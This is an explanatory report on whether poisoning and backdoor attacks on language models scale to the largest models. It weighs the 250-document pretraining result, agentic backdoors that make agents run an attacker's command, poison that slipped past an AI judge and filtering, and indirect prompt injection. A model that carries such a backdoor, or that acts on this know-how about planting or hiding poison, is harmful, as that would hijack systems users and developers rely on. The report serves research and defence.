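# Can data poisoning attacks on language models be automated and scaled to the largest models?

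## How training data can be poisoned, and what counts as large scale

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. This report concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train them on more text than any person could read, much of it from websites that anyone can create or edit, so an attacker may not need to break into any computer system. Researchers have planted misbehaviour in language models many times, but mostly in models far smaller than the commercial ones. It is disputed whether these attacks also work on the largest models, and whether the search for effective poisoning text can be automated.

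### What a model learns from, and who supplies it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size usually means how many parameters it has. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in text taken mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to turn it into a good one. They fine-tune the model on example conversations, train it on preferences (a person or another model compares two answers and picks the better one), and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers or actions that score well.

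Data from outsiders enters at both stages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: the public internet, third parties the company partners with, and its users, human trainers and researchers. For GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, OpenAI lists text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and other public datasets compiled by third parties. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes that even personal websites and blog posts can end up in training data.

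A developer can also use an entire collection assembled by someone else. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of which came from the chipmaker NVIDIA's public Nemotron collections. Any poisoned data that NVIDIA missed could also have ended up in Motif 3's training data.

Post-training data is harder, but not impossible, for an outsider to reach. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that companies often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less than the feasibility of tampering with the web. Attackers can also target preference data, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025)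 lists one such attack among its references.

Text on a web page becomes training data only if a crawler collects it and it passes the developer's filters. OpenAI calls its filters "rigorous" in its documentation for GPT-5.6. A text's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in the finished training corpus.

### Backdoors, and two other things an attacker might want

Most of the research concerns backdoors, which *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a special type of data poisoning. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

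Suppose a cookery website trains an assistant on 10,000 example chats, 50 of which were slipped in by a prankster. In each of these, the user mentions marmalade and the answer ends with a remark about the weather in Lisbon. After training, the assistant talks sensibly about soup and bread, but it remarks on the weather in Lisbon whenever a user mentions marmalade. "Marmalade" is the trigger. The weather remark is the payload, meaning the behaviour or output that the backdoor produces. The 50 chats are the poison set, and the assistant is the victim model.

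One could test the prank by asking the assistant 200 questions about marmalade. If 150 of the answers mention Lisbon, the attack success rate is 75%. This rate is not enough by itself, because an assistant that mentioned Lisbon in every answer would score 100%, and its owner would soon notice. Souly and colleagues therefore report two more measures in some of their experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of answers that stay normal when the trigger is absent. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that stay normal when the input contains something similar but not identical to the trigger, such as "marmoset". A backdoor that scores high on all three measures is hard to find with ordinary tests, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

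Success rates from different papers are not always comparable. Some experiments use a looser measure called pass@32, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers shows the payload. If a backdoor produces its payload in only 5% of answers and the samples are independent, its pass@32 rate is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists specific tokens, whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers that researchers have used in text. Payloads vary even more, from switching language to answering harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Some may be harder to plant than others. Anthropic cautions that the pretraining experiments in its joint work with Souly and colleagues used simple backdoors with low-stakes payloads, and that earlier research had found it harder to backdoor code or bypass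 a model's safety training.

An attacker might instead want to change what a model tells everybody about a subject, without a trigger, such as making it favour a political party or state that marmalade was invented in Lisbon. Many people have written about the history of marmalade, so poison that gives a false history has to compete with all of their accounts. A backdoor that links marmalade to the Lisbon weather has little such competition, because hardly anyone has written about the two together. An amount of poison that is enough for a backdoor therefore might not be enough to change a model's opinions or what it states as fact.

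The remaining aim is sabotage, where the attacker wants the model to get worse at everything. The classic method, from research on systems that sort inputs into categories, is to attach wrong labels to training examples. Sabotage is easily confused with the "denial-of-service" backdoor, a common kind that makes a model produce gibberish, but only when a trigger appears. Because sabotage makes the model perform badly even without a trigger, the developer can detect it with any standard test.

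### Counting the poison

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, which is 50 in the cookery case. The poison rate is their share of all the training data, which is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%.

If the website's collection grows to a million chats while the prankster's contribution stays at 50, the poison count is unchanged but the poison rate drops to 0.005%. If the attack depends on the rate, the prankster now has to write 5,000 chats to get the same effect, so larger datasets are harder to poison. If it depends on the count, the original 50 still work and the extra 990,000 clean chats are no defence. Much of the argument about very large models is over which of these is closer to the truth. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, 0.1% in one study, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents can be enough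 at every model size they tried.

What a given percentage of a large model's training data amounts to depends on how much text the model is trained on. The usual reference point is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which examines how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. The computation for a training run is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so with C fixed, a bigger model must be trained on less text. The researchers trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and looked for the split that gave the lowest prediction error. They found that the best N and the best D both grow approximately as the square root of C, so with a hundred times the computation, a developer should make the model about ten times larger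 and train it on about ten times as much text.

This comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. The team checked the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher on nearly every task. A model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters is called Chinchilla-optimal.

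The largest models that Souly and colleagues pretrained follow this ratio, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. To poison 0.1% of such a dataset, an attacker would need 260 million tokens, or around 155,000 documents at the 1,680-token average length of their poisoned documents. A Chinchilla-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens by Hoffmann and colleagues' projection, so an attacker would need more than 12 million documents at the same rate. This helps explain why people who assumed an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data did not worry much about the largest models.

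But the Chinchilla ratio minimizes only the compute needed to train a model to a given quality. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards for millions of users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train many models far past the ratio, because a small model trained on a great deal of data takes little compute to run. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, with 8.59 billion parameters and about 10.5 trillion training tokens.

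| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Largest models pretrained by Souly and colleagues (2025) | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 |
| LLM-jp-4, smaller version (2026) | 8.59 billion | 10.5 trillion | about 1,200 |

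A Chinchilla-optimal experiment can use a model with a realistic number of parameters but train it on far less clean data than a commercial model of the same size. If the 13-billion-parameter models had received as many tokens per parameter as LLM-jp-4, they would have trained on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly 60 times as much clean text as they actually did.

### How big is ChatGPT?

"The size of ChatGPT" is a loose phrase because ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times. People often still think of 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, an ancestor of the first version. OpenAI first withheld a parameter count with GPT-4 in 2023, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It does not publish the sizes of its current models either. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives only an order of magnitude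 for their training data, "trillions of tokens".

Outsiders have tried to estimate the sizes of closed models. The research group Epoch AI used speeds and prices to estimate that GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of its estimate for GPT-4, and warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. So a newer ChatGPT model may well have been smaller than an older one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the sizes of 97 closed models from how many obscure facts each can recall, on the theory that facts take up room in the parameters. These estimates change several-fold depending on the scoring rule, so they can't settle the size of any one model.

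The sizes of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are known more reliably. Until recently the largest had about a trillion parameters. In July 2026 the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. The news agency AAP called it the world's largest open model and said the previous Chinese leaders had 1.6 trillion. Models with about a trillion parameters still appear, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported one in October.

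Even published parameter counts can be hard to compare. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its parameters are divided into blocks called experts, and only 16 of its 896 experts process any given token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that an earlier model in the series has a trillion parameters in total but uses 32 billion at a time. That model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 16 tokens per total parameter and about 480 per active parameter. Souly and colleagues pretrained dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so it isn't obvious which of Kimi K2's counts to compare with their 13 billion parameters.

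### Four things that "scale" can mean

Most people who ask whether an attack scales are thinking of parameter count. By the formula above, a Chinchilla-optimal run with a trillion parameters takes about 6,000 times the computation of one with 13 billion, so researchers extrapolate from small models instead of testing large ones.

Data size is separate from model size. LLM-jp-4, for example, is a small model with an enormous training set. When the number of poisoned examples is fixed, the size of the training set determines what fraction of it is poisoned.

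Most experiments reproduce only part of a commercial model's training pipeline, which includes data filtering, a full pretraining run and several rounds of post-training. In some of their tests, Souly and colleagues took an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters from halfway through its pretraining and continued from there with poison mixed into the data. This is a sensible way to save compute, but a high attack success rate straight after the poisoning does not measure the backdoor's persistence, meaning how much of it would remain after further training on clean data.

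Finally, an attack can scale in the attacker's effort. Writing 50 marmalade chats by hand is easy, but finding the 50 that work best is hard, because the only sure way to judge a poison set is to train a model on it and measure the attack's success. Each trial, known as an oracle query, requires a complete training run. An attacker who cannot do this on the victim model may use a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker controls and that takes less compute to train, and hope that the poison also works on the victim. Automation helps only if the search needs few enough queries or the surrogate is similar enough to the victim model.

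An experiment can be large in one of these senses and small in the others. For example, Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. They attacked a real product, but they put the poison in a fine-tuning set they had assembled themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a stranger's web page could have got into OpenAI's own data.

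### Poisoned training data and misleading web pages

When a chatbot searches the web and repeats a false claim it finds there, the model has not been poisoned by that page, because its parameters have not changed. The false text is only in that conversation, and it won't affect a new one unless the chatbot retrieves the page again. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review of threats to AI systems, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish poisoning during training from attacks on a model already in use. The latter include indirect prompt injection, in which outside content that the model retrieves contains instructions meant to hijack it.

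A misleading page that a chatbot finds through web search can work the day it goes online, on a model of any size, but it stops working once the page is gone or the search engine drops it. Poisoned training data has to be in place before the developer collects the data, and then has to get past the filters and later training. If it does, deleting the page doesn't remove the behaviour, which is now in the model's parameters. A rough test is to switch off web search and ask the chatbot again. If the false claim disappears, retrieval was probably the cause. News that a chatbot has repeated a propaganda site is therefore weak evidence of data poisoning unless someone has checked whether retrieval was the cause.

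An attack can combine poisoned training data with a page the model retrieves later. Anthropic describes how a model might learn during training to output gibberish when it sees a trigger, then retrieve a page containing that trigger. The page would activate the backdoor but could not have created it, because the model had already finished training.

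## Three positions: toy demonstrations, a practical threat, or feasible only for some attacks

As late as 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a long survey of open problems, called the vulnerability of language models to poisoning "poorly understood". Researchers have since run much bigger experiments. They mostly agree on what those experiments found but disagree about what the results imply for a model like the one behind ChatGPT. Some see toy demonstrations, some see a practical threat, and others think the danger is real for certain attacks and unproven for the rest. These groups overlap somewhat, since several researchers have signed papers on more than one side.

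### Toy demonstrations

Sceptics commonly argue that success in poisoning experiments is weak evidence that an attack would work against a real company, because the experiments make the attacker's job easier. They usually cite only some of the reasons at a time. The payloads are gibberish or fixed strings, and the victim models are small by commercial standards. Most experiments leave out the filtering and post-training that a commercial model goes through. The most sophisticated methods of designing poison also need a kind of access to the victim model that no outsider has.

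The most useful evidence for sceptics comes from Souly and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, who write in their paper's ethics statement that "we do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". An end-to-end attack runs from the planted text to misbehaviour in the finished product, and they made this concession because they did not show a backdoor lasting through realistic post-training. The Decoder was sceptical because the payload was gibberish, which it called "a limited form of misbehavior that poses little danger to advanced systems".

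Among named researchers, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to making a sceptical case. *Position*, their essay, argues that research on attacking and defending language models is making little progress. They say the goals of poisoning work have become vague. An attacker used to want an image classifier to give one wrong label, which is easy to count, but might now want a chatbot to spread misinformation. Developers also train explicitly against most such behaviour, so the poison has to work against the rest of the training, and later training stages "can overwrite poisoning in previous stages". There is also no good measure of how effective a piece of poison is, which an algorithm would need to improve it step by step. Finally, a rigorous test means training a model from scratch both with and without the poison, and a single training run of a leading model can cost millions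 of dollars.

That last complaint also limits sceptics, who can't show that an attack fails on a leading model if nobody can afford to test it there. Rando and colleagues are criticizing the quality of the evidence, for defences as much as for attacks. They also discuss a counterargument, that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real systems.

Complaints that research assumes unrealistic attackers predate ChatGPT. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that reported success often depended on particular, sometimes unrealistic, choices of model architecture and training procedure. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) concluded that the field was held back by unrealistic assumptions about what attackers can do and by the amount of computing needed to optimize poison. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse,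 Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that "research is often too generous with the attacker". Poisoning papers, in particular, assumed that the attacker could alter an impractically large fraction of the training data.

None of these three works is specifically about large language models, and Grosse and colleagues also found that all six kinds of attack they considered, including poisoning and backdoors, are relevant in practice. They suppose that an attacker can reach 1% of a company's data, and object that most academic attacks need more. That objection is now somewhat weaker, because in the largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored, the poison made up less than two millionths of the training text.

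### A practical threat

People who see a practical threat start from the finding that attacks need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, regardless of model size. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, collecting more training text doesn't weaken the attack and gives the attacker more web pages to poison. Souly and colleagues conclude that "attacks do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier". They add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

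*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) repeats this argument as a reason to think poisoning may become more practical as models grow. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2025 International AI Safety Report used the 250-document result to argue against the intuition that bigger datasets dilute the risk. *TARE* (2026), a study of what it takes to defend against backdoors, reproduced the levelling-off at 250 documents in a different experimental set-up.

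Poisoning is a threat only if an attacker can get at the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a vast literature had assumed this. They asked whether a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" could do it, and described their attacks as "immediately practical". Their best-known example would have cost $60 and targeted datasets of captioned images. The example closest to language models targeted the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute and a partner in the work of Souly and colleagues, wrote of poisoned web text that "almost anyone can create this content".

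*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) included a harmful payload and a complete round of post-training, both of which sceptics had found missing from earlier work. The team poisoned only the pretraining data of agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands on a user's computer. After post-training, the agents still ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Larger models were more vulnerable in every configuration the team tried. The researchers "expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe at production scale", but say that confirming this would take a bigger pretraining budget than theirs.

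Rando and Carlini co-wrote both this study and the sceptical *Position*. In the agent study, they partly answer their own objection that later training can overwrite poison. Three of *Position*'s four authors have co-written at least one of the papers that the case for a practical threat rests on.

There are also replies to the objection that developers filter their data. *TARE* describes filtering as "a constant-factor tax". If a filter removes nine out of ten poisoned documents, the attacker has to write 2,500 documents instead of 250, which is still very few. The blog post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes poisoned data that got past an AI judge even though the researchers had told the judge exactly what the attack was and how they had carried it out.

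The tax argument holds as long as some of the poison gets through. But some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and rewriting may remove some kinds of poison entirely, so that writing more doesn't help. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting removed gibberish-type poison, but most of the false claims they had planted to change a model's beliefs survived. The size of the tax therefore depends on the payload, and gibberish is the payload with the best evidence that a small, constant number of poisoned documents is enough.

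### Feasible only for some attacks

The middle view is that poisoning works well on fine-tuning data and for simple payloads, but that nobody has shown an outsider planting complex behaviour in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) through its pretraining data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the second point explicitly. It accepts the 250-document result and says the finding "raises the plausibility of data-pipeline poisoning", but argues that this does not by itself prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy of sending private data to an attacker. The payload was gibberish rather than data theft, and the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

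Anthropic also writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Hu and colleagues did plant a harmful behaviour, but their payload was a fixed string that the model could memorize. They did not show that a poisoned coding agent could insert flaws tailored to each program it edits. They also don't know what happens to poison during midtraining, a stage after pretraining in many recent training recipes that gives extra weight to high-quality text.

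It isn't obvious whether complex attacks need more poisoned data than simple ones, and finding out would take an experiment. To output a fixed string, a model only has to learn one association, whereas to insert a tailored flaw, it has to infer what the attacker would want in a program that no poisoned document mentioned. That seems like it should take more poisoned data. But larger models are better at generalizing from a few examples, so they might need less than small ones.

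Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents needed, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. If that is right, the drop from millions of documents to 250 matters less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to plant the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

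*TARE* gives two reasons to doubt that moving second helps the developer much. First, sampling ordinary text from the model or running a standard test is very unlikely to reveal the trigger. Second, a developer who learns of the poison may have no useful clean copy from earlier in training to restart from. If 250 poisoned documents are spread uniformly at random through the training data, the first appears on average about 1/251 (0.4%) of the way through the run, so going back to a copy that is certainly clean means starting almost from the beginning. Poison confined to one identifiable batch of data is much easier to deal with.

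The middle view is more confident that attacks on fine-tuning are feasible, but that depends on who the attacker is. Poisoned fine-tuning data has a strong effect, but outsiders can rarely reach post-training data, which Hu and colleagues describe as "usually privately curated and safe". A dishonest contractor might manage such an attack, while a stranger with a website probably could not. Pretraining data is easier to reach, but the effect of poisoning it has to outlast everything the developer does afterwards.

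### Which of these claims can all be true

Most of the claims behind these three positions can be true together. In one paper, Souly and colleagues claim that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly grows with model size, concede that they have not shown a complete attack, and leave complex behaviours to future work. A sceptic who quotes the concession and a security researcher who quotes the finding are therefore both quoting the paper accurately.

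However, a constant poison count isn't enough to show that attacks get easier, rather than just no harder, as training sets grow. That conclusion also assumes that a bigger training set gives outsiders more chances to contribute. This is true if the developer crawls more of the open web. If the developer instead licenses a library of books or has a language model write new training text, the dataset grows but outsiders gain no new chances, and stricter filters could even leave them with fewer than before. A constant count would still protect the attack from dilution, but it wouldn't make the attack easier to carry out.

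Sceptics and people who see a practical threat make opposite predictions about the same attack on the same model. Sceptics expect an attack that has worked in separate experiments to fail when it must get through filtering, full-scale pretraining and post-training in turn. The others expect it to work, perhaps better on a larger model. Nobody has published an experiment that would show which prediction is right.

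Extrapolating from smaller models doesn't settle whether poisoning would work on the largest ones, because the effect of model size differs between attacks. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of a planted command after post-training, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference for one company over another. Both findings may well be correct, since a command tied to a trigger is very different from a general opinion about companies. Any extrapolation to a frontier model therefore has to specify the kind of attack.

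For an outsider's attack to work, enough poisoned text has to get into the training data, the model has to learn the payload from it, the payload has to survive later training, and the trigger has to occur while somebody is using the model. Each group of researchers has tested some of these steps and assumed the others. Carlini and colleagues studied how poison gets into datasets and relied on existing literature for its effects. Souly and colleagues put the poison into the data themselves and measured what the models learned. Hu and colleagues also measured the effects after post-training, but they too assumed that the poisoned documents were already in the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that poison would get into the training data and, in separate experiments, trained small models on data they had poisoned themselves.

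Nobody has shown that an outsider can take over an AI agent with 250 web pages. That claim combines the best result for each step of an attack, and those results come from different conditions. The figure of 250 comes from documents full of gibberish, while Graf and colleagues based their estimate of entry into the training data on readable questions and answers. Hu and colleagues got their strongest results with poison making up 0.1% of the training text, a percentage that Souly and colleagues think unrealistic for large models. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to a few thousand documents, the attack still worked occasionally but was far weaker, although they tried this only with the less effective of their two kinds of trigger. The best argument for the middle view is probably that the text that passes filters most easily, the text that a model learns fastest and the text that does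 the most harm may all be different.

### Demonstrated in a laboratory, usable by an attacker

Anthropic announced that adversaries can backdoor models "by injecting just 250 malicious documents into pretraining data". The statement is accurate, but injecting the documents is the hardest part for an attacker, whereas the researchers could do it easily because they owned the data.

Retellings of the result tend to omit such conditions. In *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, a feature for the trade publication IT Pro, Anand (2026) cites the 250-document figure, then claims that a few hundred files can "easily evade detection" and that malicious inputs can stay in a system "indefinitely". However, Souly and colleagues left data filtering and backdoor detection to future work, and when they continued training one of their backdoored models on clean text, the backdoor slowly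 weakened.

Academic surveys do something similar. Zhang and colleagues write, without qualification, that "Web-scale poisoning is practical". Their first example is the attack on captioned images, and their second involves documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. Both examples suit a survey of generative AI as a whole, but neither shows that anyone can poison the pretraining data of a frontier language model.

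The word "poisoning" is sometimes also used for altering one's own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can do. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a security researcher did this in about an hour for under $100. The experiment is a good reason not to trust a copy from a stranger, but it isn't evidence about whether that stranger could have reached the original developer's training data.

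The opposite mistake is to treat a missing demonstration as evidence of safety. Researchers can't responsibly put poisoned text on the live web to see whether it ends up in a commercial model, which is why Graf and colleagues simulated their insertions. The absence of known cases doesn't prove much either. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but a successful backdoor is designed to be hard to notice. The same argument applies to any danger that leaves no trace, so it justifies uncertainty but not the belief that attacks have already happened.

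Rando and colleagues sensibly suggest that a paper should state whether it studies real-world security or aims at scientific understanding, and that readers should judge it accordingly. By that standard, the 2023 work on web datasets is about security, while the near-constant poison count is mainly a finding about how models learn, which can be correct but of little use to an attacker.

### The questions on which the positions part

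1. **Does the poison count stay nearly flat beyond 13 billion parameters, and for payloads harder than gibberish?** The practical-threat view depends on this.
2. **Does poisoned fine-tuning data work on commercial and very large models as it does on small open ones?** The middle view takes this for granted.
3. **Can an attacker compute effective poison with gradients on a surrogate model and use it against a different victim?** *Position* and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* both give reasons for doubt.
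4. **Can an attacker find good poison by trial, or have a language model write it, without a great many oracle queries?** The documents in the agent study came from a language model, so an attacker may not need mathematical optimization at all.
5. **Does planted behaviour survive later training, and does a larger model keep more of it or less?** The agent study and the work of Graf and colleagues point in different directions.
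6. **Can an outsider get enough poison past crawlers, filters and rewriting?** Anthropic thinks this limits attackers more than the poison count does.
7. **Do the published results hold when other people repeat them?** Few groups can afford large pretraining runs, and companies change their closed models without notice.
8. **What does an attack cost, and what would it cost to test one properly?** An attack could be cheap for the attacker and still too expensive for researchers to test at full scale, in which case the dispute could last a long time.

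## How much poison a larger model needs in pretraining

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. In a 2024 experiment, Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and others poisoned 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker needs about 7,100 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison a Chinchilla-optimal model with 600 million parameters, and about 12 million documents for a model with a trillion parameters. Under this assumption, each new generation of models would be harder to poison because it trains on more data.

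The 2024 experiment could not test the assumption. As Souly and colleagues point out, it used the same number of training tokens for models of every size, so 0.1% was the same number of documents each time. Finding out whether the percentage or the number matters required increasing the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data for each combination, giving 24 set-ups. They ran each set-up three times with different random seeds,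 producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this payload partly because its effect can be measured in a model that has only been pretrained. Such a model has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests and will answer them with or without a trigger, so a backdoor that makes it answer them would have no measurable effect.

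The measure of gibberish was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the text's tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n). A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Random text has a much higher perplexity than fluent text.

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages that it had not seen in training, once with the trigger at the end of the passage and once without, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is noticeably degraded by then. That threshold is a judgement by eye, but its exact value matters very little, because the results were far from borderline. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above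 200 in models of every size by the end of training, and with 100 it never rose much in any of them. However, an average over 300 passages doesn't show how often the backdoor worked.

One result in the charts that Anthropic published with the study doesn't fit well with the idea that clean data dilutes the poison. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model, at 600 million parameters, had by far the highest proportion of poison in its data, but it was the last to show the backdoor and showed it most weakly. Its final increase was about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the 7-billion and 13-billion models. With 500 documents, the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

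The 250 poisoned documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. A poison rate of 0.1% would require 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many. For the 600-million-parameter model, trained at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the data.

### Why the count fits the results better than the rate

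The runs with half and double the usual data are the best evidence that attacks don't depend on reaching some percentage of poison, even one much smaller than the 0.1% previously assumed. These runs change the amount of clean text without changing the model. In the 600-million-parameter model, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents among 6 billion tokens, a rate of 0.0028%, but succeeded with 250 among 24 billion tokens, a lower rate of 0.00175%. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it also failed at the higher rate, 0.00084%, and succeeded at the lower one, about 0.0005%.

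The researchers tried only three amounts, so success and failure alone are weak evidence that the number needed is "near-constant". They show only that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents for each model. It could have been 110 for the smallest dataset and 240 for the largest, and the same runs would have succeeded. The training curves narrow the range. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the output began to degrade once training had reached about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the 2-billion model it took 100 to 200, and in the smallest model 150 to 250. So there is no sign that the larger models needed more, and they may have needed slightly fewer. In the largest models, the runs with 100 documents also seem to have fallen just short of the threshold. For one payload, 250 was the smallest of the three amounts that worked, and there is no evidence that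 it is a universal threshold.

The number of poisoned documents needed could stay flat as models grow for two reasons. Clean text may barely dilute a backdoor, since almost none of it contains the trigger. Or clean text may dilute the backdoor, but larger models learn from fewer examples, and the two effects happen to cancel. Souly and colleagues mention the second possibility. Their main runs can't separate the two explanations, because model size and dataset size rose together. Their runs with half and double the data favour the first explanation, but only over a fourfold range of data and only in models with 2 billion parameters or fewer.

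Which explanation is right matters little to a developer who sticks to 20 tokens per parameter, but it matters a great deal to one who trains a small model on an enormous dataset, because the amount of clean text then grows while the model stays the same size.

### Density, order and gradient steps

The team ran some more detailed tests on the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from many stages of training. They planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. This is somewhat harder to learn than producing gibberish, because the model must still write sensibly.

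Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's parameters once per batch, which is called a step. Starting from a copy of the model saved halfway through pretraining, the researchers varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Overall poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted the attack success rate, and the amount of clean text in between made little difference.

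Density was a partial exception. When the researchers packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total before the backdoor worked. They guess, but have not tested directly, that a model has to take a certain number of *sequential gradient steps* on poisoned data, a gradient step being one adjustment of the parameters. If 50 chats about marmalade and Lisbon are all in one batch, the algorithm averages what they have in common into a single adjustment. If they are spread across 50 batches, the model gets 50 adjustments, each starting from where the last one left off.

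If the guess is right, it helps attackers, or at least doesn't hinder them, because a few hundred documents scattered through a web-scale dataset will almost never share a batch, so each one gets its own training step. It would also weaken Anthropic's remark that an attacker who can guarantee one page in the dataset could simply make that page longer. One very long page would help only if the developer's software cut it into pieces and shuffled them into different batches.

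The researchers also tested whether a model already trained on a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each on batches made entirely of poisoned examples, at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment). All three copies had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, many more than 250, which fits the finding that an attack needs more poisoned examples when they are densely packed.

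This shows that clean text seen before the poison gives no protection. When the team continued training the last copy on clean data alone, however, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The backdoor also became more precise. Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but further clean training mostly stopped this. A backdoor planted early in pretraining may therefore end up weaker than one planted late, but also harder to notice.

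### Models trained far past 20 tokens per parameter

The 13-billion-parameter model's training data contained 250 poisoned documents, or about one per billion tokens. If the dataset grew to 16 trillion tokens, to match the smaller LLM-jp-4 model's ratio of tokens to parameters, the same 250 documents would appear once every 64 billion tokens. The backdoor could build up only if it persisted through those gaps.

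The number of documents the attacker would need depends on which rule continues to hold. The table gives the number under each rule for a model with 13 billion parameters and documents of 1,680 tokens.

| If the poison needed… | With 260 billion tokens | With 16 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| stays at a fixed number of documents | 250 | 250 |
| grows with the square root of the dataset | 250 | about 2,000 |
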